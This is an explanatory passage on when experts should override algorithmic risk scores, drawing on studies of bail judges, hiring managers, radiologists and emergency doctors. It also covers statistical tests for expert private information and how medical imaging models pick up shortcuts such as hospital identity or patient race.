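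The researchers also could not know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. They got part of the answer from applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, though this estimate was imprecise. Compared with red applicants chosen ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This comparison may make the test look more accurate than it is, because the firm eventually hired these people, and the applicants it never hired may have been worse.

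Hoffman and colleagues therefore have good evidence that managers often overrode the test for bad reasons, but they can't tell what share of the exceptions were mistakes. Some managers may have had valuable information. The researchers also warn that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### The missing outcomes in bail decisions

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when an American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. This is the same selective-labels problem as with child-welfare calls.

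*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6. It recommends detention when the score for a new arrest is 6, as it was in about 16% of cases.

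The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and they detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The outcomes of the lenient overrides are known, but they are easy to misread. Among all released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, meaning they missed a court date or were arrested again. The rate was 14.8 percentage points higher among people released against the algorithm's advice than among those released in line with it, which works out to about 29% and 14%. About 71% of the lenient overrides therefore ended without recorded misconduct.

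That doesn't mean the judges were right 71% of the time. Most defendants in a group the algorithm rates as high-risk can still stay out of trouble, and the judges may have had a higher threshold for detaining people. A more useful test is whether the judges could have released the same number of people with less misconduct by choosing different ones.

Just over half of the overrides are harsh, and these have no outcome to check because the defendants were detained. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all of these defendants would have committed misconduct when released, to 98%, if none would have.

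In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by starting with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so the outcomes were known. They had an algorithm choose which of these defendants to detain until its release rate matched a stricter judge's, then compared the results. They concluded that an algorithm could substantially outperform judges. But the judges had not been working with the algorithm, so the study did not test how often they would be right to override it.

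Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning defendants to judges almost at random within each rotating shift. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, even though some judges release many more than others.

The researchers estimated what share of defendants with scores below a given cutoff would commit misconduct if all of them were released. For each judge, they plotted the misconduct rate among the people released from this group against the share of the group the judge had released. They fitted a straight line to the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

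The researchers repeated this for different cutoffs to estimate how much misconduct would follow if the court released people strictly in order of their scores. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but preferred to release more or fewer people would perform exactly as well as the algorithm.

The researchers estimate that 90% of judges had higher misconduct rates among the people they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. Across all cases, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges would have had lower rates by releasing the same number of people at random, though the standard error is 14 percentage points.

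The surprising result that so many judges could do worse than chance arises because the misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants but an estimated 14.7% among all defendants. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 9% is very uncertain. Because the judges detained only a small group, a standard error of one percentage point on the 14.7% becomes about six points on the 9%. The judges may have done no better or worse than random selection.

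The comparison with the algorithm is firmer, although it depends on extending a line beyond what most judges did. A curved line gave an even lower misconduct rate for releasing everyone, 13.5%. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Judges might also have cared more about preventing violence than about missed court dates. The researchers repeated the analysis using only arrests for violent offences, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm in the cost-weighted version. The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so the judges and the algorithm have nearly the same target. Arrests are still an imperfect measure of crime,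 since they also depend on where the police look.

The judges had little chance to learn anything the algorithm missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. An expert who has examined a patient or known a family for years may have much more information that the algorithm lacks.

### What the better judges did

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and this doesn't seem to have been luck. Each judge's performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

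The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have, such as a description of the charges or a note that the defendant was mentally ill.

To test this, the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges, using only the facts that the original algorithm used. The better judges made more accurate decisions than the algorithm imitating them, while the weaker judges made less accurate ones. When the weaker judges departed from their usual pattern, the cause was mostly noise, the same inconsistency that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described. The better judges' departures partly reflected useful information.

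The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff noted, which predicted more. They were also more likely to demand money for release, while the better judges more often required counselling or addiction treatment.

Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants the algorithm rated low-risk. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably fall as a result.

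In a survey, the better and weaker judges gave similar accounts of how they used the facts that the algorithm considers. But when deciding whether to require money for bail, the weaker judges put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

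In these comparisons, the researchers counted a judge as "better", or high-skill, if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A judge with an 80% chance of being worse than the algorithm would therefore be in the high-skill group. The researchers' estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to pick out the 10% who beat the algorithm. The findings show how the clearly weak judges differed from everyone else, but they may not show how to beat an algorithm.

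Judges who override well would also be hard to identify from their CVs. Years of experience, a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not predict a judge's performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only statistically significant result among eight characteristics, so it could easily be due to chance.

### When the algorithm has the wrong facts

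An expert is more likely to improve on an algorithm when its inputs are faulty. This happened at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the system miscalculated some risk scores for a time. Researchers could later compare the score a worker saw with the correct one.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two research teams' findings from the county. In a study that preceded the one on expert consistency, De-Arteaga and other researchers found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers evidently had enough other information about the families to notice that some scores did not fit them.

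Noticing a miscalculated score is different from beating an algorithm that works properly. The managers and judges above were mostly competing with correctly calculated scores. A hotline worker can notice that a score is much too low for a family with a long record of earlier reports, even if the worker couldn't predict better than the correct score. But software in daily use does break, and an average taken while it is working doesn't include the benefit of having someone who notices its errors.

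The other team, Cheng and colleagues, found that workers' judgment reduced the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. The workers may have corrected an unfair algorithm, but the smaller gap does not show that they identified the children at risk more accurately, because equal rates of investigation are right only if the underlying need is equal.

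### Disagreeing with the score for other reasons

Experts sometimes override an algorithm even when they don't think its prediction is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their old habits. Misconduct by defendants barely changed. The judges probably followed the recommendations more often because releasing the wrong person had become more dangerous for their careers, not because they briefly trusted the algorithm's accuracy more.

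A recommendation can also partly protect a judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge could face for a decision, apart from any information it contains. If so, the same judge with the same opinion of a defendant might override the recommendation in one system and follow it in another.

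In Virginia, judges who had risk scores for sentencing gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores. Lee and colleagues cite this as a case of judges changing an algorithm's effect in practice. Youth may predict reoffending and still be a good reason for mercy. Unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, a sentencing judge may pursue several legitimate aims, so a later offence would not prove that the leniency was an error. Discretion can also do harm unrelated to prediction. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

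In other cases the expert may hardly use the score. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two algorithms that were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw a score from one of them, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

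The officers may have had good reasons to rely on essays and recommendation letters. But if an officer rejects an applicant with a score of 9 and would have rejected the same applicant with a score of 6, we learn little from the rejection about whether the officer can spot the algorithm's mistakes. Counting such cases as overrides mixes deliberate corrections with decisions the officer would have made anyway.

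### A radiologist judges 546 disagreements

A result from medicine looks completely different. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, examined 650 consecutive chest scans from their hospital in Boston. A program cleared by the American regulator had searched each scan for lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers, and recorded their number, size and position. Eighteen specialist radiologists could see this output when they wrote their reports.

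The program and the report agreed fully on only 104 scans, or 16%. Digumarthy, a chest radiologist with 21 years of experience, reviewed the other 546. He agreed with the original report on all but two, which would mean that the radiologists were right in 99.6% of those cases.

This figure is hard to compare with the results for judges and managers. The study counted a scan as discrepant if the two sides differed on anything, including the size or number of nodules too minor to affect treatment. In 206 of the 546 scans, those were the only differences. The radiologist may not have thought such nodules worth describing precisely.

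The researchers classed the disagreements on the other 340 scans as clinically important. In 180 of these scans, the disagreement was about whether a nodule was there; in 70, its size; in 50, which lobe of the lung it was in; and in 40, whether it was solid or partly transparent. Even this group may include some minor cases. The paper says that important nodules are generally at least 6 mm across, but two of its examples of important nodules missed by the program measured 4 mm and 2 mm.

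Digumarthy was also not independent in the way a biopsy result is. He was one of the study's three researchers, who had expected to find substantial discrepancies. He worked in the hospital's chest-imaging division and, going by the paper, may have written some of the original reports. When he reviewed a scan, he could see both the program's output and the report, so he knew which answer came from a radiologist.

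Even an honest, careful adjudicator can repeat the first radiologist's mistake, because radiologists with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes. In the image-labelling experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, two people's judgments were more strongly correlated than a person's and a program's. If the first radiologist mistook a nodule for a blood vessel, a second might do the same, and their agreement would count against the program even though it was right.

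How much this matters depends on what the disagreement is about. A specialist who looks carefully at a scan can usually tell which lobe a nodule is in, so Digumarthy's opinion is good evidence in those 50 cases. It is weaker evidence of whether a faint spot is a nodule. It can't show whether a nodule was cancer, and the study did not use later scans or biopsies to find out. The alerts that German radiologists rejected in breast screening had much the same problem.

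The paper acknowledges that it relied on reports and adjudication to decide what was correct, and that the radiologists had seen the program's output, which may have led them to agree with it more often. The true rate of disagreement could therefore be higher than 84%. This doesn't make the 99.6% more reliable, because that figure depends on who was right when the radiologists and the program disagreed.

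The study gives the hospital good reason to distrust this program's measurements and positions. To find out how often its radiologists are right to reject a nodule the program marked, the hospital could show the disputed spots to outside radiologists without saying who had reported them, and check the patients' later scans for growth.

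## How can one test whether the expert knows something the algorithm does not?

Meehl's broken-leg cases take their name from an example in which an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. An observer who knows that he has a broken leg puts the chance that he will go this Friday close to zero.

The observer is right to override the table because its 90% is an average over Glotz's Fridays, and he could walk on nearly all of them. She knows that his leg is broken this Friday, and that he rarely goes out on the few Fridays like this one. The broken leg is private information, which is evidence the expert has that is missing from the algorithm's inputs.

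An expert without private information would struggle to beat a table of past outcome rates. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains why mathematically. Suppose we score forecasts by their average squared error, and cases with the same inputs must get the same forecast. The best forecast for each group of such cases is then the share in which the event happens. A table with enough data estimates that share, so an expert with the same inputs can at best match it.

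An expert who spots every broken leg can still do worse than the table if she also finds exceptions where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians find too many exceptions. Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on 10 Fridays out of 1,000. An observer who overrides the table only on those days gets 10 more predictions right than the table does. But suppose she also overrides it on 40 other Fridays, because he looks tired or the film has bad reviews, and he goes anyway on 36 of them. Those overrides gain her 4 correct predictions and lose her 36, so overall she gets 22 fewer right than the table.

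Meehl's answer to a clinician who says "This one is different" was to count how often such claims had proved right. Recht objects that scoring by averages makes the formula almost certain to win, and that people care more about their own case than about the average. That is a good reason to question what a decision should aim for, but we still usually need the expert's record to settle a dispute about what will happen. An observer who only has a feeling about this Friday needs that record, while one who can confirm a broken leg does not, because we already know from other people how a broken leg affects what they do.

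### Swapping the expert's judgments

Comparing error rates doesn't show whether an expert knows something the algorithm doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded number, an unrecorded number and some luck. The algorithm uses the recorded number exactly. The expert sees both numbers but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate than this expert, even though only the expert knows anything about the unrecorded number. Another expert who ignores the unrecorded number might also do worse than the algorithm.

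The researchers propose a test that can tell such experts apart, using past cases with known outcomes:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors in these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgments, so that each case gets the judgment the expert gave to the other. Leave the outcomes where they are and count the errors again.
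4. Repeat the third step many times, and find how often the shuffled judgments do at least as well as the real ones.

The null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same inputs, the expert's judgment is statistically independent of the outcome. If that is true, randomly swapping the judgments within pairs of such cases should not tend to make them less accurate. If the swapped judgments are rarely as accurate as the real ones, we can reject the null hypothesis.

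In an invented example, a doctor decides whether to admit 24 patients, who form 12 pairs with identical inputs.

| Number of pairs | Whom the doctor admitted | Who deteriorated | Errors per pair | Errors per pair after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One patient | The patient she admitted | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Both | One patient | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | One patient | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Both | Neither | 2 | 2 |

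Swaps change the number of errors only in the first five pairs, where each swap adds two. There is a 1 in 32 chance that the coin flips produce no swaps in those pairs, so the shuffled judgments do as well as the real ones about 3% of the time. Alur and colleagues settle ties at random, which would halve this figure. This is fairly good evidence that the doctor noticed something about the patients in those pairs that the inputs left out.

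Yet she made 12 errors in total. A formula has to treat both patients in a pair alike, so it must make one error in each of the first five pairs. If it sends everyone else home, it makes only one more, for a total of six. That is half as many as the doctor made, even though she has information that the formula lacks.

### Forty-four informative pairs

Alur and colleagues found much the same in real data on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates these patients' risk from nine inputs, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient fainted. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back to be admitted within 30 days.

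The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions about whether to admit were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, in line with guidelines, would have been right for 60% of patients. It would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 42 swaps would have added errors and two would have removed them. Chance would produce this result less than once in 1,000 times, so the doctors were probably using information beyond the nine inputs. They may have known who was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score.

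A swap changed the number of errors in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. The study is therefore strong evidence that the doctors had private information, but it gives little indication of how useful that information was. Admission may also have affected the outcome. An admitted patient may be more likely to get an urgent procedure than an equally ill patient at home, and the procedure then makes the admission look correct. The researchers think this problem is limited, because a separate specialist usually decided on procedures and because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back.

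Rejecting the null hypothesis implies that no algorithm restricted to the same inputs could capture everything the expert knows. It doesn't show that the expert is more accurate, or that she is right in a particular dispute. If the paired cases are similar but not identical, she may have responded to a recorded difference between them, which an algorithm could have used too.

If the test fails to reject, the expert may still know something the algorithm does not. When the researchers used only 100 pairs of the bleeding patients, five swaps added errors and one removed them. The p-value was 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, although the doctors knew as much as before. The test can also miss expertise if the sample contains no cases where the expert knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, or if it combines a few well-informed doctors with many who have nothing to add.

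### When the expert's action changes the outcome

The test assumes that the expert's judgment doesn't affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the Georgia State advising programme, where advisers were trying to change students' outcomes. The advisers recorded which of 20 actions, such as telling a student to see an instructor, they took in 5,269 meetings. The researchers found that five of the actions were related to later grades or persistence in college in ways that the students' administrative data did not explain.

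Passing the test is weaker evidence of private information for an action than for a pure prediction. Suppose an adviser sends students to a tutor at random, and tutoring works. The students she sends will do better than others with the same data, so the action will pass the test even though she knew nothing about them beyond the data. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone can't establish that an action worked because the adviser chose the right student for it. A helpful action can also look harmful if advisers reserve it for students whose troubles are missing from the data.

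The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes, which mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. In an example based on a real case, a student could not walk long distances because of a medical condition. The adviser made a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades that semester.

### Cases that look the same to every model

Pairing doesn't work well for inputs such as chest X-rays, because no two are identical. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) replace the requirement of identical inputs with *algorithmic indistinguishability*. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as eight particular programs or all decision trees up to a certain size. A group of cases is indistinguishable to that class if, within the group, every model's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcome.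 Formally, |Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α* for every model *f* in the class, where *X* is the inputs, *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small number. The models may be good at identifying a high-risk group of patients, but they can't distinguish the patients within it who are ill from those who aren't.

The method divides all cases into such groups and measures whether the expert's judgment predicts the outcome within each. In groups where it does, a simple regression turns the judgment into a forecast. In the others, the regression gives the judgment no weight and forecasts the group's average outcome.

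Within each group, this forecast's mean squared error is lower than any model's in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome, minus an allowance of 2*α*. For example, suppose half of a group have a disease, and a doctor says "yes" for half of the group and is right 70% of the time. The covariance is 0.1, so her judgment reduces the error by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

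The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading programs from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They used the majority view of five radiologists as the ground truth and compared three other radiologists with the programs. Overall, the three did no better than the programs. But all eight programs flagged the same 148 X-rays, and in that group the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without the condition.

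The radiologists were little or no more accurate overall than the programs. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the programs judged 106 correctly. Two of the radiologists judged 107 correctly, and the third 97. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 who had the condition.

The radiologist's judgment is more useful as evidence than as a verdict. The chance of the condition was 72% in the whole group, 79% among the patients this radiologist flagged and 49% among those cleared. The radiologists had only the X-rays, as the programs did, so they had no private information in the strict sense and must have read something in the images that the programs missed. The ground truth may also favour the radiologists, because other radiologists supplied it.

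In a second task, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had solved it. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Even so, people's guesses predicted success within every group of photographs that the method treated as indistinguishable to small decision trees. People did have extra evidence in this task, since they saw the whole photograph.

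In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data on the bleeding patients. Grouping 2,893 of them by identical values on the nine inputs produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. The new method reduced these to seven larger groups, and the doctors' decisions still carried information that small decision trees could not extract from the inputs. On 724 other patients, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

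The researchers also looked at rules that would consult doctors about only some groups of patients. One rule left the decision to doctors in a single group and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who could have gone home, it cut the share admitted from 77% to 54%. It caught 97.4% of those who needed admission, short of the minimum of 99% that guidelines call for. The rule might also do worse on new patients, because the researchers chose it from 2,187 possible rules using results from the same 724 people.

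### What to ask in a single dispute

These methods need hundreds of past cases. In a single dispute, one can ask the expert to name the fact that makes this case different. If a doctor wants to admit a bleeding patient despite a low score, "She fainted" is a poor reason to override the score, because fainting is already one of its inputs. "She takes blood thinners" is a better reason, though the score may reflect part of the drug's effect, for instance if the drug has lowered her haemoglobin.

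The next question is how strongly the fact bears on the outcome. The table's 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that Glotz will go to the cinema. To bring the chance below 50%, a fact must be more than nine times as common on the Fridays when he stays at home as on those when he goes. A broken leg easily meets this test. If he looks tired twice as often on the Fridays when he stays at home, his tiredness lowers the chance only to 82%, and the observer should still expect him to go.

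If nobody knows how strong the fact is as evidence, the hospital can add the reason for each override to its records of past disagreements. An expert who can't name any fact may still be right, as the radiologists sometimes were, but then the main reason to believe her is her record.

### Adding the missing fact to the algorithm

If doctors have an advantage because they know who takes blood thinners, the hospital can make blood thinners a tenth input and repeat the swap test with all ten. If the advantage disappears, and there are still enough pairs to detect it, it probably came from knowing about blood thinners. More of this kind of information is becoming usable. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes how to fine-tune language models to find useful signals in written records that the existing decision-makers have not used.

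Some facts are too rare for this. If a fact turns up in one patient in 10,000, a dataset of 3,617 probably doesn't contain it, and there are many other rare facts. A language model may get around this problem because it can apply general knowledge about broken legs to a note that mentions one, without needing examples of what Glotz did the last time.

But someone has to discover the fact and write it down. Alur and colleagues point out that a patient's use of blood thinners may be missing from the records if she has had little contact with the health system. A doctor can ask her. The Georgia State advisers also learned about students' circumstances by talking to them, so a college that replaced the advisers with an algorithm would lose that source of information. As a compromise, the expert can write down what she has found and let the algorithm set its weight. The 2024 method accepts written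 comments as well as yes-or-no judgments.

### Consulting a likely dissenter

A colleague may have knowledge that both the algorithm and the person handling the case lack. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) propose predicting which expert would disagree with the algorithm and asking that person for a second opinion.

Researchers have tried two ways of finding the expert most likely to disagree with the algorithm. The simpler one trains a separate model on each expert's past judgments. The other starts with a single algorithm trained on all the experts' judgments and calculates how its answer would shift if one expert's judgments counted slightly more. If the algorithm's answer is "yes", the system recommends the expert whose judgments would shift it furthest towards "no".

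The test data were six doctors' ratings of the quality of 98 colposcopies, which are magnified images of the cervix. The doctors disagreed on about two-thirds of the images. For those images, the single-algorithm method found a doctor who disagreed with the algorithm 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the separate models. The ratings were subjective, so the study can't show whether the dissenting doctors were right, and the researchers did not test whether consulting them improved decisions.

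Another experiment, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), found that when second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, people who could request them followed wrong AI advice less often without rejecting more of the correct advice. This benefit may not extend to a system that looks for dissenters, because the opinions it supplied would mostly disagree with the AI.

If a hospital consults a doctor because she is likely to disagree, her disagreement alone is weak evidence that the algorithm is wrong. She should have to explain what the algorithm missed, so that her colleagues can check it.

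## When an algorithm finds a pattern nobody expected, how can one tell whether it is real?

Algorithms can also pick up information that experts miss. If a program flags an X-ray in which a radiologist sees nothing wrong, it may have found a sign of disease that nobody has described before. Or it may have found a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with the answer.

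A radiologist's surprise at a pattern is evidence that the pattern isn't real, because radiologists have looked at many X-rays and would probably have noticed most strong signs of disease. But experts can learn something new from an algorithm only if it sometimes surprises them.

Suppose that 5% of the unexpected patterns algorithms find are real, and that 90% of the real ones and 30% of the shortcuts pass a test. Passing triples the odds that a pattern is real, which raises the probability from 5% to 14%. Passing a second test with the same error rates raises it to 32%, and a third raises it to 59%. As with combining two opinions, this works only if the tests' errors are unrelated, so it helps to use different kinds of tests.

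Surprise is weaker evidence against a pattern when experts have had little chance to learn it. Radiologists don't usually know a patient's race or use it in diagnosis, so they have had no reason to learn which features of an X-ray might predict it. The standard scale for grading arthritis in knee X-rays comes from decades-old work on white British patients and could easily leave out signs that matter in other people. Algorithms later found unexpected patterns in both areas.

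### A model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. They trained one network on X-rays from both hospitals, then tested it on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

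| Test patients | Share with pneumonia | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 10% | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 34% | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 1.2% | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined group than on either hospital's patients alone. The AUC here is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. Pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so in almost three-quarters of the combined group's pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray gave an AUC of 0.861.

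A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions also contained enough information to identify the hospital.

To see whether networks would exploit this, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The rise at the original hospitals is clear, though, and the patient's hospital was the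 only information that had become more useful for predicting pneumonia.

The network in the table had also learned something about pneumonia itself, since it did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai. A single model can learn both a real pattern and a shortcut. The serious mistake would have been to take the 0.931 as a measure of how well the network detected pneumonia.

In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The images with and without the disease often came from different sources, and the models relied partly on text markers and other features that differed between the sources. Newer image networks may be more accurate, but training still rewards a model for recognising the hospital if the hospital predicts the disease in the training set.

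### Testing at a new hospital

One can catch such a shortcut by testing the model somewhere the cue no longer works. An easier check is to measure accuracy separately within each hospital. This would have exposed the problem with the pneumonia network before anyone tested it in Indiana.

Scoring each hospital separately doesn't catch shortcuts within a hospital, though. At Mount Sinai, 41% of the portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 33% of those from the emergency department. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's X-rays in inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

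A more surprising pattern passed the test at new hospitals. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms, although radiologists generally believe the task is close to impossible.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, gives the results for each pair of chest X-ray collections. Networks trained on one of three American collections and tested on another had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for identifying Black patients. They did about as well on new patients from their own collection, so a metal token used at one hospital couldn't explain the result.

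A shortcut can still pass this test if it exists at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. As Zech and colleagues explain, a model could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well on X-rays from many hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in patients who have just arrived in an emergency department. These patients need the diagnosis most because nobody has treated them yet.

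A model can also do worse on new data without having used a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic, and the patients or their illness may have changed. A drop like this is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model used one.

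### Removing the suspected cue

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can remove the cue and see whether the model gets worse, or give a model only the cue and see how well it does. Ranking the pneumonia X-rays by hospital alone was a test of the second kind, and it showed that the hospital could account for much of the network's apparent success.

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether other factors could explain how networks predict a patient's race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96. Networks trained on images from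 a single hospital location or a single type of equipment could also predict race.

They also blurred the images, added noise and filtered out the broad shapes, leaving only fine texture. The radiologists on the team couldn't tell that some of the filtered images were X-rays, yet the networks still predicted race well from them. Banerjee and colleagues divided chest X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one of them left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that saw only one square had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on the square.

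These results show a weakness of removing cues one at a time. If the same information appears in several places, a model can lose any one of them and do just as well, so the test can wrongly suggest that the model wasn't using that cue. Removing a large part of the image may also destroy real evidence of disease. Zech and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving the images unchanged and choosing patients so that the hospital no longer predicted pneumonia. This works even if nobody knows which part of the image identifies the hospital, but someone must first suspect that the model is relying on the hospital.

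Gichoya and colleagues never found the source of the race signal, and other results conflict with theirs. Jabbour and colleagues predicted race from 1,296 patients' chest X-rays with an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that a difference in training may explain this, but they didn't have the data to check. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, and that these predictions also worked at another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not work well there. They seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients.

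The ultrasound result doesn't refute the X-ray result, because the two kinds of image may contain different information. We can be fairly confident that something in American chest X-rays predicts recorded race across hospitals, but we can't tell whether it comes from patients' bodies, from how hospitals take the pictures, or from both. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

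A pattern can help an algorithm predict recorded diagnoses but mislead it about who has the disease. Suppose doctors at a hospital diagnosed a disease less often in Black patients who had it than in other patients who had it. A network trained on the hospital's records could learn to recognise patients' race from their images and lower its estimates for Black patients. A radiologist looking at the same image could not tell that the network was doing this.

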